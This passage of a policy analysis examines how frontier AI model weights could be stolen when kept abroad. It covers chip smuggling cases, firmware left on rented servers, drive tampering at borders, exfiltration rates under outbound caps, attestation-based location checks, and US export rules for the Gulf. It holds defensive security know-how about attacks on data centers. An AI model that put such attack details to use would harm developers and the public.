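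Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance links against states, even with several encryptors in series. The NSA's use of layered encryption for classified data is good evidence that it can be done. But an encryptor is a computer attached to a line that the attacker may control, and encryptors from different companies may share a chip or a software library. An attacker can also send malicious data to an encryptor remotely at any time, which isn't possible with a drive in a locked case.

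If the answer is no, the problem extends beyond training, because links between offices and data centers would still carry code and research ideas, which are small enough to leak despite any cap on data transfer.

### Training split between countries

Under the physical-media rule, a training run split between Abu Dhabi and Virginia would have to send updates by plane instead of exchanging them every hour. A 5.6-terabyte update fits on one drive, so the limit is delivery time, which would be about a day with customs and security checks. The 90-day run in the table would then have about 90 exchanges instead of 2,160.

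It isn't clear whether a large training run would still work if copies of the model exchanged updates only once a day. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers trained small language models on separate groups of machines that communicated about 500 times less often than usual, and the models performed as well as those trained normally. If a training step takes ten seconds, copies that exchange updates daily would run about 8,600 steps between exchanges, about 17 times as many as in that experiment, and would drift much further apart. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning, for example, might tolerate daily exchanges.

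Developers could also divide reinforcement learning by task. The foreign site would use the model to generate practice answers and send back only text, while training stayed in Virginia. The foreign site would not have to send updates home, but it would regularly need new weights, so some of the developers' newest checkpoints would still go abroad.

Two American sites a few hours apart by road could exchange drives several times a day without going through customs. The rule therefore makes training across a border considerably harder than training across several sites in one country. A developer that adopted it would probably train at home and send finished models to its foreign sites, which would take only occasional trips.

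### Carrying a drive across a border

A customs officer can copy the file from a courier's encrypted drive in minutes, but the copy, like data intercepted from a cable, is useless without the key. Like local engineers, couriers shouldn't hold the key or be able to get it. The developer should encrypt the file itself before writing it to the drive, rather than rely on the drive's built-in encryption. In 2018, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that they could bypass this encryption on several popular drives.

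Tampering is the bigger danger. An officer who alters a drive's internal software, or swaps in an identical drive, could get malicious code past every firewall and into the enclave. Stuxnet reached Iranian machines with no internet connection partly through infected USB sticks. A site can reduce this risk by putting the drive in a tamper-evident case, reading it on an isolated machine, checking the file's digital signature and then destroying the drive.

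Possible tampering is easier to detect when a courier carries a drive across a border than when the checkpoint travels over a cable. Someone can copy a cable's traffic for years without the developer finding out, but a courier knows when a drive was out of sight and can report it. The developer can then discard that copy, replace its key and send another. A direct flight also exposes the drive only to the countries at either end, unless the plane diverts. But the host country controls one of those borders and could routinely hold every drive for three hours, after which the developer could no longer infer much from a delay.

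## How chip diversion bears on weight theft

Chip smuggling and weight theft are different risks, though public debate often treats them as one because either could help a rival such as China catch up in AI. Smuggling provides only computing power, while weight theft provides only the model and leaves nothing missing for an inspector to notice.

Chip diversion, which means getting chips to a buyer or use that export rules forbid, affects weight theft. A thief needs chips to run a stolen model and can study them to learn how to attack similar ones. A company that rents chips at a site may also end up close to someone else's weights.

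### Running a stolen model

Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 15 of them can hold a 2-terabyte model. Two ordinary servers have 16, which would leave about 250 gigabytes for processing conversations. If the thief first compressed the model to a quarter of its size, four chips could hold it.

Serving the public takes far more chips. If 10 million people each ask ten questions a day and get 500-token answers, the service must generate 50 billion tokens a day, or about 580,000 a second. If one 16-chip copy generates 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, which is a rough guess for a model this size, the service needs about 116 copies, or 1,900 chips, running nonstop. Busy hours might double that, and a model that reasons at length before answering could need ten times as many.

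An intelligence service doesn't need to offer a stolen model to the public, though. A thousand AI agents looking for software flaws around the clock, each writing 30 tokens a second, would need six copies of the model, which would take 96 chips in 12 servers. Any government that can steal frontier weights can get 12 servers, so export controls on chips can't stop it from running the stolen model, but they do limit how many people and agents can use it.

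China also has legal sources of chips. It makes some of its own, and the United States now reviews export license applications for certain chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, made this change in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

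Chip controls may make weight theft more attractive. A chip shortage hinders training most, since training can take tens of thousands of accelerators for months, and a country that steals a finished model skips that step. Looser controls wouldn't necessarily protect the weights, because a rival with more chips could run more copies of a stolen model and keep training it.

### How many chips go astray

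Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even if all 140,000 were H100s, an older chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, together they could hold more than 5,000 copies of the 2-terabyte model.

Criminal cases account for fewer chips. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) covers four American cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. If an eight-chip server costs about $400,000, $974 million would buy roughly 19,000 chips. That total must leave out most of the largest case, since *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reported that prosecutors had charged three people over at least $2.5 billion of servers from the American maker Super Micro.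 Even with that case counted in full, the police have probably caught a small part of the trade, unless the think tank's estimate was much too high.

The cases also show how the chips travel. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes several methods that prosecutors allege:

- In Tampa, the buyer on paper was a real estate company that had never completed a property deal.
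- In Los Angeles, exporters labeled shipments for Malaysia or Singapore, which didn't need licenses at the time.
- In Houston, a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and put on the name of a brand that doesn't exist.

Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure," according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. Each server has a little over 2 terabytes of accelerator memory, so two could run the 2-terabyte model with room to spare, and 74 could run 37 copies. That would be enough for a large hacking operation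 but not for a popular chatbot.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, is the case that bears most directly on data centers. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in a prepared statement that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after Huang answered questions on December 1, 2026, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. It also reports that American officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive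 of spying for China. Singapore's government says its own inquiry, into possible false declarations about server purchases, isn't about espionage.

Nobody has alleged that Megaspeed stole model weights. But cloud companies buy chips and rent out computing, so a front company set up to acquire chips could also rent machines to an AI developer. A developer looking for data center space in Southeast Asia should therefore check a provider's physical security and how it got its chips.

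The routes in these cases run through Southeast Asia and Taiwan rather than the Gulf. That is mild evidence in the UAE's favor, although investigators may have looked harder elsewhere.

### Taking chips apart

A smuggled accelerator contains no weights, but its buyer can practice physical attacks on it in a laboratory. Smuggling thus gives other countries the same opportunity that a host government has with spare chips.

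The secret keys inside the chips are a smaller problem because each accelerator has its own. A developer can keep a list of the chips it owns and refuse all others, much as *TEE Anchor* proposes for server processors.

Chips taken from the developer's own site are more dangerous because they are on the list of approved chips. Someone can get hold of one without stealing it from the site, since accelerators fail often and operators commonly send faulty ones back for repair or replacement, with correct paperwork. A developer with valuable weights should remove a chip from the list as soon as a technician pulls it out, and destroy faulty chips on site rather than return them.

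Stricter export controls would do little to prevent laboratory work, which needs perhaps a few dozen chips. A capable intelligence service could buy that many through an ordinary company in almost any country. Bulk smuggling matters for training because training takes thousands of chips.

### Renting next to the weights

A company in Shanghai can also rent a server in Malaysia and log in over the internet. CSIS pointed out that this can divert a chip's computing power even if the hardware stays secure. Counting the chips during an inspection would not reveal this, because none would be missing.

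Chinese companies rent chips abroad on a large scale. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they use data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train their models. At a Senate hearing on December 3, the chairman, Tim Scott, called remote access to chips in those countries and Singapore "unacceptable," according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The senators were concerned that renting helps Chinese companies train their own models. The risk of weight theft depends mainly on what the renter shares with the developer.

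If the two use different buildings, they may share little more than the landlord's staff and administrative systems. In the same hall, they might also share storage, switches or the management network. An intruder who controls a rented server can probe these shared systems without getting past the site's outer defenses or sending anyone to the building.

Machines also pass from one customer to the next. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its management controller, and returned the server. When Eclypsium rented the same server again, the change was still there. A malicious renter could leave harmful firmware on a machine that a developer later rents. The developer can prevent this by using only new machines, or by reinstalling and checking all the firmware before loading any weights.

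American rules now restrict renting out computing power, but only above a set volume. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to data centers anywhere in the world that rent significant computing to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," with linked data centers counted together. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. That is too few to train a frontier model quickly, but enough to run 50 copies of a stolen one. A spy needs only one server to get a position near someone else's weights.

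The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. A Chinese retailer or social media company could therefore still be a large and lawful customer at a site where an American developer keeps its weights. Just Security said the UAE's limits on renting to Chinese customers disappeared in July along with the export licenses that imposed them. The rule partly replaces those limits.

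The rule may still help developers indirectly. Data centers now have to find out who owns their customers, including through subsidiaries, so they can no longer plausibly say they don't know who those owners are.

A thief might also run a stolen model on rented chips, but would then face the same problem as the developer, because the weights would be in the memory of machines in someone else's building.

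### Counting racks and locating chips

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips, and pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tons. A rack with 72 accelerators is taller than a person, needs liquid cooling and costs millions of dollars. An inspector can count racks in an afternoon, and an operator would struggle to explain a missing one. The "trust-but-verify" approach to the Gulf relies on the same argument.

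The argument works well for a campus in Abu Dhabi, where thousands of racks are supposed to be in a few known buildings and an American company runs many of the machines, but it is weaker for the rest of the market. Brookings notes that chips such as the H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, which is about the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal. Companies still sell eight-chip servers like those in the Taiwanese case, which two people can lift.

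Inspectors can also miscount. According to EconoTimes's account of the Super Micro indictment, the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but these were non-working dummies, and the real servers had gone to China. The indictment also describes a recording from that December in which a broker and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, and a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

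A better inventory would use attestation instead of stickers, because dummy hardware can't produce a valid cryptographic signature. A developer that already relies on attestation to protect its weights could run this inventory every hour from its home country.

The same signature makes it possible to check roughly where a chip is. For example, a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away. A chip on Hainan, the island province in southern China, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so its reply would take at least 20 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. To fake the location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key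 and use it to sign replies on a machine near Singapore.

The check would let a developer withhold the decryption key for its weights from a machine that reports being at the site but responds from too far away. That would help against a laboratory in another country, but not against the host.

No American law required location checks as of early December 2026. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By November it was one of three chip security bills the Senate might add to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster,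 a cosponsor, said Nvidia's people had told him "yeah, of course we can do this," though only privately and never in writing.

The bill might not lead to location checks even if it becomes law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's reading of the March version, points out that on-site audits or inventories would satisfy it, and that the Commerce Department would choose the method. The audits only have to be "periodic," so a site could anticipate one and prepare. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits to prevent this. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

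Surprise inspections would also help protect weights if the inspectors did more than count chips. They could check the seals on racks, compare each server's memory modules with the repair record and look for unauthorized devices. The inspectors would have to be engineers rather than auditors, and the home state would need the host's permission to send them in without notice. Inspectors who can open the racks are also insiders, so they would need the same vetting and escorts as the technicians.

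## Training, serving and storing models abroad compared

The same accelerators can train a model or use one to answer customers' questions, so even an inspector with access to every rack at a foreign site would have trouble telling what the site is used for. The difference matters a great deal for the risk of weight theft. The table compares training a model, serving a finished one and storing an encrypted copy, assuming the developer follows good practice in each case.

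| | Training | Serving | Storing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, and how long they exist | New checkpoints for months, because a crash would otherwise destroy the work | One encrypted file per site and up to thousands of decrypted copies in memory, for as long as customers use the model | One file, perhaps for years |
| Readable weights | In the accelerators throughout the run | In the accelerators throughout the service | None, if nobody decrypts the file there |
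| Data that has to leave | Progress logs, plus any checkpoints sent home | Every answer, day and night | None |
| Who and what needs access | Many researchers, and code that they change daily | A few administrators and one stable program, which takes input from millions of strangers | Almost nobody |
| How the model ages | It is the developer's newest, and worth most at the end of the run | Each new release lowers its value | It loses value, but the key must stay secret for as long as the model matters |
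| What else a thief could learn | Training code, data, methods and unannounced abilities | Customers' questions and the serving software | Roughly how big the model is |

A developer choosing a location also needs to know how much riskier each kind of work becomes when it moves abroad, because a risk that is equally large in the US is not a reason to stay there.

### Training

A training run abroad puts the developer's best model within the host's reach before anyone else has seen it. How much a thief gains depends on when the copy is taken. A checkpoint saved halfway through a run has used about half the computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Very roughly, then, the halfway copy is as good as a fully trained model built with methods eight months old. A copy from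 the last week of training is nearly as good as the finished model. It may also not have had its safety training yet, in which case the thief would not need to remove it.

The number of checkpoints has a limited effect on the risk of theft, because the developer can delete old ones and a thief wants only the latest. But each extra copy is another that someone could leave in a poorly protected folder.

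Access to the weights is harder to restrict during training than during serving. Researchers stop a training run, inspect the model, change the code and start again, and any program involved in the run may be able to read the weights. A developer can review a serving program once and then lock it against changes, but locking training code would mostly stop the research.

Training abroad also exposes a developer's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow that a developer might protect its weights more strongly than its methods, but their top two levels of protection for methods include shielded rooms and limits on where researchers may travel. Flying researchers to Abu Dhabi to oversee a training run would work against those travel limits. The developer could keep them in California and have them log in remotely, but the training code would still run in the host's territory.

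Outbound traffic is easier to limit for training than for serving, because nobody outside the company needs to reach a training cluster and little has to leave it except measurements of progress. If those measurements came to 10 gigabytes a day and the developer capped traffic at that amount, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to remove a 2-terabyte model. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut that to 50 days. Many training runs last longer than that, so the developer would still need to notice the theft. The developer could send finished checkpoints home on encrypted drives.

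Developers also have less need to train models abroad than to serve them there. Brookings notes that training depends far less on location than serving, which works better close to users. Cheap power and foreign investment can still make a foreign site attractive for training, but training at home doesn't make the product slower.

### Serving

Serving has the largest network attack surface of the three because its machines accept input from anyone with an account. A flaw in the software that reads this input can let an outsider take control. In August 2025 the security company Wiz reported a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's software for serving models. An attacker without a login could have used them to take over a server and copy its models. Nvidia fixed the flaws, and nobody is known to have used them.

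Hackers probably pose a greater threat to model weights during serving than during training, which reverses the usual ranking. But they can reach a server in Virginia as easily as one abroad, so this is no reason to avoid serving abroad.

Serving a model abroad usually adds a copy of its weights, because a developer that serves a model in the UAE almost certainly serves it in the United States too. A thief can then choose the weaker site. A training run can be in one place, so moving it abroad replaces a domestic site instead of adding a foreign one. This is a small point in favor of training abroad, but it doesn't outweigh the value of the model being trained.

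A serving site also has to stay connected to outside networks. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* explains that customers in some places can require the company to run its models on accelerators in their own region, but logins, routing, analytics and text extraction from uploaded files may still happen elsewhere. Every request may therefore involve traffic between the site and systems in other countries, which gives a thief inside the site plenty of legitimate traffic in which to hide a transfer of stolen weights.

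### Storing

Storing an encrypted model abroad is the safest of the three, and the attacks that threaten a serving site mostly fail against it. A host that forged attestations, as university researchers did in 2025, could obtain a key only if the developer had set up a server to release keys to that site. A developer that only stores a model there never does this. The machines can also stay switched off, and nobody needs to visit them.

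The main weakness of storing encrypted weights abroad is that the host can keep a copy of the file and open it if the key ever leaks, even years later.

Using the backup also creates risk, because the developer must either move the file to another country or release the decryption key on site. Releasing the key turns the storage site into a serving or training site, probably during a crisis, when the developer has the least time to check the machines.

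A developer can avoid depending on one key by splitting the weight file in two. It generates a random file as long as the weights, combines the two bit by bit, and stores the result in one country and the random file in another. Either file alone reveals nothing about the weights' contents, however much computing power its holder has, but anyone with both can recover the weights in minutes. Splitting a 2-terabyte model this way requires one extra hard drive.

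Storage can also prepare a site for serving. The developer sends the encrypted model to Singapore a week before release and supplies the key on launch day, so the weights can't be read there until the model is on sale.

### Research on unreleased models

A company's researchers also run inference on models it hasn't released. Brookings groups this work with training as the riskiest to do abroad, and there is a good case that it is riskier than training.

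A model in training is unfinished for most of the run, while one in internal use is complete and may be months ahead of anything competitors have. The people using it are often working on its successor, and their prompts contain plans, code and the results of failed experiments. The prompts are held unencrypted in the same accelerators as the weights, so a host that could read either could probably read both.

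Internal use is safer from hackers than public serving because it has a few thousand vetted users instead of millions of public ones, and it sends out much less text. Its main danger comes from the host, which is the part of the risk that changes when the work moves abroad.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the selective view, which keeps training at home and lets inference go anywhere, because it would allow the most sensitive work abroad. A better rule would keep every model at home until its public release. A home-state auditor could check compliance without visiting the host country, because the developer's key server at home records which weight file it unlocked at which site. The rule would still let the best released model go anywhere, so a government worried about that model would need a further limit.

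### Halfway arrangements

The simplest compromise is to send only older models abroad, following the "N-1" pattern that a G42 executive proposed for chips. The developer can change how long it holds models back without rebuilding anything. But a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon can still do so a year later.

Sending only small models also limits what a thief gains, but a small file is easier to steal. At 1 megabyte per second, a 100-gigabyte model takes 28 hours to leave a site, compared with 23 days for a 2-terabyte model. A developer that relies on an outbound cap should therefore lower the cap when it sends a smaller model.

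Splitting a working model between two countries would let the host steal at most half of it, but the model would run slowly. The foreign site could run the first half of the layers and send the intermediate results to a data center at home, which would run the rest. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometers from Virginia, so a signal in optical fiber needs at least 110 milliseconds for the round trip. If every token needs a round trip, the model can write at most nine tokens a second for each user, and the foreign site no longer makes answers faster.

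The larger problem with splitting the model this way is outbound traffic. A large model might pass about 10,000 numbers from one layer to the next for each token. At two bytes per number, that is 20 kilobytes, around 5,000 times the size of the text. A site that handled a terabyte of text a day would have to send out 5,000 terabytes of intermediate results. At that speed, a thief who took over the whole connection could remove a 2-terabyte model in about half a minute. An outbound cap high enough to allow this traffic would do little to slow theft, and the split would hide only half of the layers.

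A more promising division keeps the large model at home and puts a small one abroad. The small model drafts several words at a time, and the large model checks them together, which takes fewer round trips. The best weights stay in the home state, but most of the computing does too, so this doesn't help a developer that went abroad because it lacked power at home.

Developers can also install a model in a customer's own isolated facility. Google sells a version of its cloud that customers run in their own buildings, with no outside connection if they prefer. In August 2025 it named several Singapore government agencies among the early users of its Gemini models on that system. Isolation shuts out remote hackers almost completely, since a thief has to get into the building, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring the machines or withholding a key in an emergency. This is a reasonable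 choice when the developer trusts the customer and is worried about everyone else. When the customer is the government that the developer is worried about, the security of the weights depends entirely on the hardware.

### What companies serve from the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Companies seldom announce where their weights are, but readers can infer some locations from sales pages. If a company promises to process a customer's requests only in the UAE, it must have a working copy of the model there. A company can also run a model in a country without making such a promise, so the lack of one doesn't show that the weights are elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, says that requests to its "Global" service may run in any region where it has deployed the model.

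In November 2025, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether processing on reserved capacity in the UAE stays there (Ramakrishnan, 2025). The accepted answer was that the model runs inside Microsoft's UAE data center, including its operations in memory, although some monitoring data may leave. When a model runs locally like this, a host's access to the building matters to the risk of weight theft.

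The table lists the newest general-purpose OpenAI model that each service promised to run in the named place. The Microsoft rows are from the company's June 2026 list.

| Service | Where the model must run | Newest model | 
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for organizations, October 2026 | UAE | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Microsoft, reserved capacity | UAE | GPT-5.1 |
| Microsoft, reserved capacity | Singapore | GPT-4.1 |
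| Microsoft, reserved capacity | United Kingdom, Japan or Australia | GPT-5.4 |
| Microsoft, reserved capacity | France | GPT-4o |
| Microsoft, shared service | Anywhere in the European Union | GPT-5.5 |

The models in the Gulf and Singapore lagged behind the newest releases. Microsoft's list dates GPT-5.1 to November 2025 and GPT-4.1 to April 2025, so in June 2026 they were seven and fourteen months old. ChatGPT in the UAE also lagged. According to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, OpenAI's UAE service started in August 2026 with only GPT-5.2, then eight months old, though Microsoft had put GPT-5.6 on sale in July. By late October the UAE had GPT-5.5 and one member of the GPT-5.6 family, but no GPT-6 model.

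The delays may not reflect a security policy. They fit OpenAI's statement that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain environments, but a shortage of accelerators or local customers could also explain the Gulf delay. France had a similar gap that distrust is unlikely to explain, since Microsoft presumably doesn't trust France less than the UAE. The newest model Microsoft offered on reserved capacity there dated from 2024. French customers could get newer models from the service that covers the whole European Union, so Microsoft had little commercial reason to put them in France specifically.

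The delay may also be shrinking. In July, Microsoft announced an Asia-Pacific zone that keeps the processing of "frontier OpenAI models" within the region, though customers can't tell from that promise which country holds the weights. Microsoft first released GPT-6 Astra through a limited-access program, and StorageReview listed prices for it only on the Global service and in an American zone. Customers who wanted a guaranteed location at launch could therefore choose only the United States.

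Anthropic's models reach many customers through other companies' clouds, so a host country may deal with Amazon or Google rather than Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reports that companies rely on regional guarantees when they use Claude through Amazon's and Google's services, while Microsoft's version for Europe was still marked "Coming 2026." In late 2025, Google listed Singapore among the places where its cloud customers could run Claude Sonnet 4.5. War damage has left Amazon's Bahrain region effectively offline, which reduces Amazon's capacity to serve any company's models in the Gulf. This evidence does not establish where the newest Claude and Gemini models run.

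OpenAI also stores customers' chats and files in ten regions, including Singapore, India and the UAE, but the location of this data doesn't show where the model weights are. According to updates in OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), storage in the UAE and Singapore became available in late 2025, when the company did not yet offer to run its models exclusively there. A government that wants to know where a model is should ask where inference runs.

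### What Stargate UAE is for

G42 is building the Stargate UAE cluster, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the planned campus around it the largest of its kind outside the United States. Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* quotes the Abu Dhabi government's description of its purpose as "nation-scale compute, and low latency inferencing," which suggests it will be used to serve models.

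EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported on October 26 that G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026 but had given no date. The UAE is also redesigning the wider campus after the Iranian attacks, and *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the effect on the schedule isn't known.

Stargate UAE is to use Nvidia's GB300 systems, which can train models as well as serve them. Its first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the planned site, would power about 100,000 accelerators at roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling. Elon Musk's xAI opened its first large training cluster in Memphis in 2024 with the same number of older chips. So OpenAI could train a large model on even this first fifth if it chose to.

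OpenAI's principle of keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America makes this less likely. An outsider with a site's power records could also probably tell whether it was training models or serving customers. Accelerators in a large training run work in step, so the site's power use rises and falls sharply, while demand from customers changes with the time of day. The outsider could not tell customers' questions from researchers' questions to an unreleased model, because both are ordinary inference.

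G42's commercial plans could make the site harder to protect. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to export AI services and has said the infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes points out that this figure is only a potential reach and that no method was given for it. Serving even a small fraction of those people would mean sending out a great deal of text, so the cap on outbound data would have to be high enough to allow it.

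### Frontier training outside the home state

Chinese developers already train models in rented data centers abroad. In a case The Wall Street Journal described in June 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data, used about 300 rented servers there, and planned to carry the resulting model home. Three hundred servers are too few to train a frontier model today, but the company accepted nearly every exposure in the training column of the table because it couldn't get enough good chips at home.

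Gulf developers have also trained models in the United States. In 2023 a G42 company trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, on a supercomputer in California, which put an Emirati model's weights within reach of the American government. Jais was far from the frontier and its makers published the weights, so stealing them would have been of little use.

No American developer is publicly known to have trained its leading model in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. This is weak evidence that none has, because developers rarely name the data centers they train in, and a company that trained a model abroad would have good security reasons not to disclose it.

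## What export rules, contracts and treaties can secure

The United States isn't currently enforcing any general rule against keeping frontier weights in the Gulf, so the decision belongs mostly to the developers. Under the selective view, developers could keep weights there only under certain conditions. Those conditions protect weights only if someone checks that the host and the operator comply, violations have consequences, and a theft would be detected. The US government wrote detailed conditions for weights in January 2025 but abandoned enforcement before any company had to comply.

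### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Federal Register, 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials wrote in the preamble that they issued the rule because advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, hack computers and run mass surveillance.

The Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework added model weights to the list of goods that need an export license. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except those whose weights anyone can download. The threshold was to rise as the best open models improved.

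According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the legal text, a developer needed a license to send covered weights to any country. Officials would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allies. Companies headquartered in those 19 countries got an exception that let them keep weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, if the site met certain security terms. Microsoft could therefore have kept a covered model in Abu Dhabi, but G42 would probably have been refused a license to hold one.

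BIS set these terms for sites holding covered weights:

- **Storage.** The weights had to be on devices that no other organization used.
- **Output.** The operator had to work out how much data each connection to the weights legitimately needed to send, and limit it to that rate. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, it had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.
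- **Audits.** The site had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard for commercial clouds that hold unclassified American government data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year.
- **Buildings.** Server areas could have no windows. The site needed constant patrols, or intrusion alarms with a 15-minute response, and defenses against tampering. It also needed a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
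- **Staff.** The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and run a program against insider threats.

Companies that wanted standing approval to buy chips for foreign data centers also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and network equipment from their supply chains, report twice a year how many chips each facility had, and let BIS inspect. They could serve covered models abroad but needed permission to train one outside the 19 countries. If they broke the terms, BIS could withdraw their approval worldwide and refuse them more chips.

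This would have given the government far more visibility and leverage than it has now. But the terms were better suited to keeping out China than the host government. The staff rules excluded people who had worked for Chinese intelligence but could have admitted a former officer of the Emirati security services. Nothing required developers to keep their decryption keys outside the host country. The regular reports covered chips and, for some operators, customers, but not which weights were at which site.

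The output limit was also looser than it sounds. Copying 2 terabytes in six months requires only about 127 kilobytes per second, so almost any busy service would have exceeded the limit, but it could keep running through a narrow interface without having to slow down.

The rule also applied to some foreign developers, because it treated a model trained abroad on controlled American chips as subject to American law. A Chinese company that trained a covered model in Malaysia would have needed an American license to transfer it to China, and officials would have refused by default. The company would not have needed a license if it had published the weights.

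### Two days before the deadline

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The security terms for model weights weren't due until January 15, 2026, so no site ever had to meet them.

The rule has not been repealed, however. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule remained legally in effect because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. It also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public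 how it would use its discretion.

A developer that has sent covered weights to the Gulf without a license may therefore have broken a law that the government is not enforcing. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to bring a case, though a company could argue that it relied on the announcement. A company that shipped weights in December 2026 could be prosecuted until December 2031, under at least one new president. That gives a cautious company some reason to keep records of where its weights went, but it gives the government no information about them in the meantime.

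### Licenses for G42 and Humain

Older rules still required licenses for chips going to the Gulf. On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not spell them out. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was still discussing the requirements with the companies that day and promised to monitor them.

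The Middle East Institute's policy memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the approvals as a precedent for further deals. The approvals gave officials good leverage because they covered only part of what the buyers wanted. According to Just Security, G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, so it would soon have had to apply for another license, which officials could have refused if the first site had gone badly. The department also reportedly used the approvals to press the UAE over its investment pledges. A government that bargains over money and security together may give up some of one for the other.

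The licenses controlled chips rather than weights. They let officials ask about security at a site, but no enforced rule required an American developer renting those chips to get a license before loading its best model onto them. The arrangement also got little testing, because only a first batch of chips, of undisclosed size, had reached G42 when the rules changed again in July.

### The July 2026 rule

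Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the new rule, which took effect on July 10 and appeared in print four days later. It moved the UAE into the group of countries that includes America's closest allies, and it removed license requirements for advanced chips going to three kinds of buyer:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces.
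- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027. After that they lose the approval unless BIS extends it, and they must apply again if they have not become American companies.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

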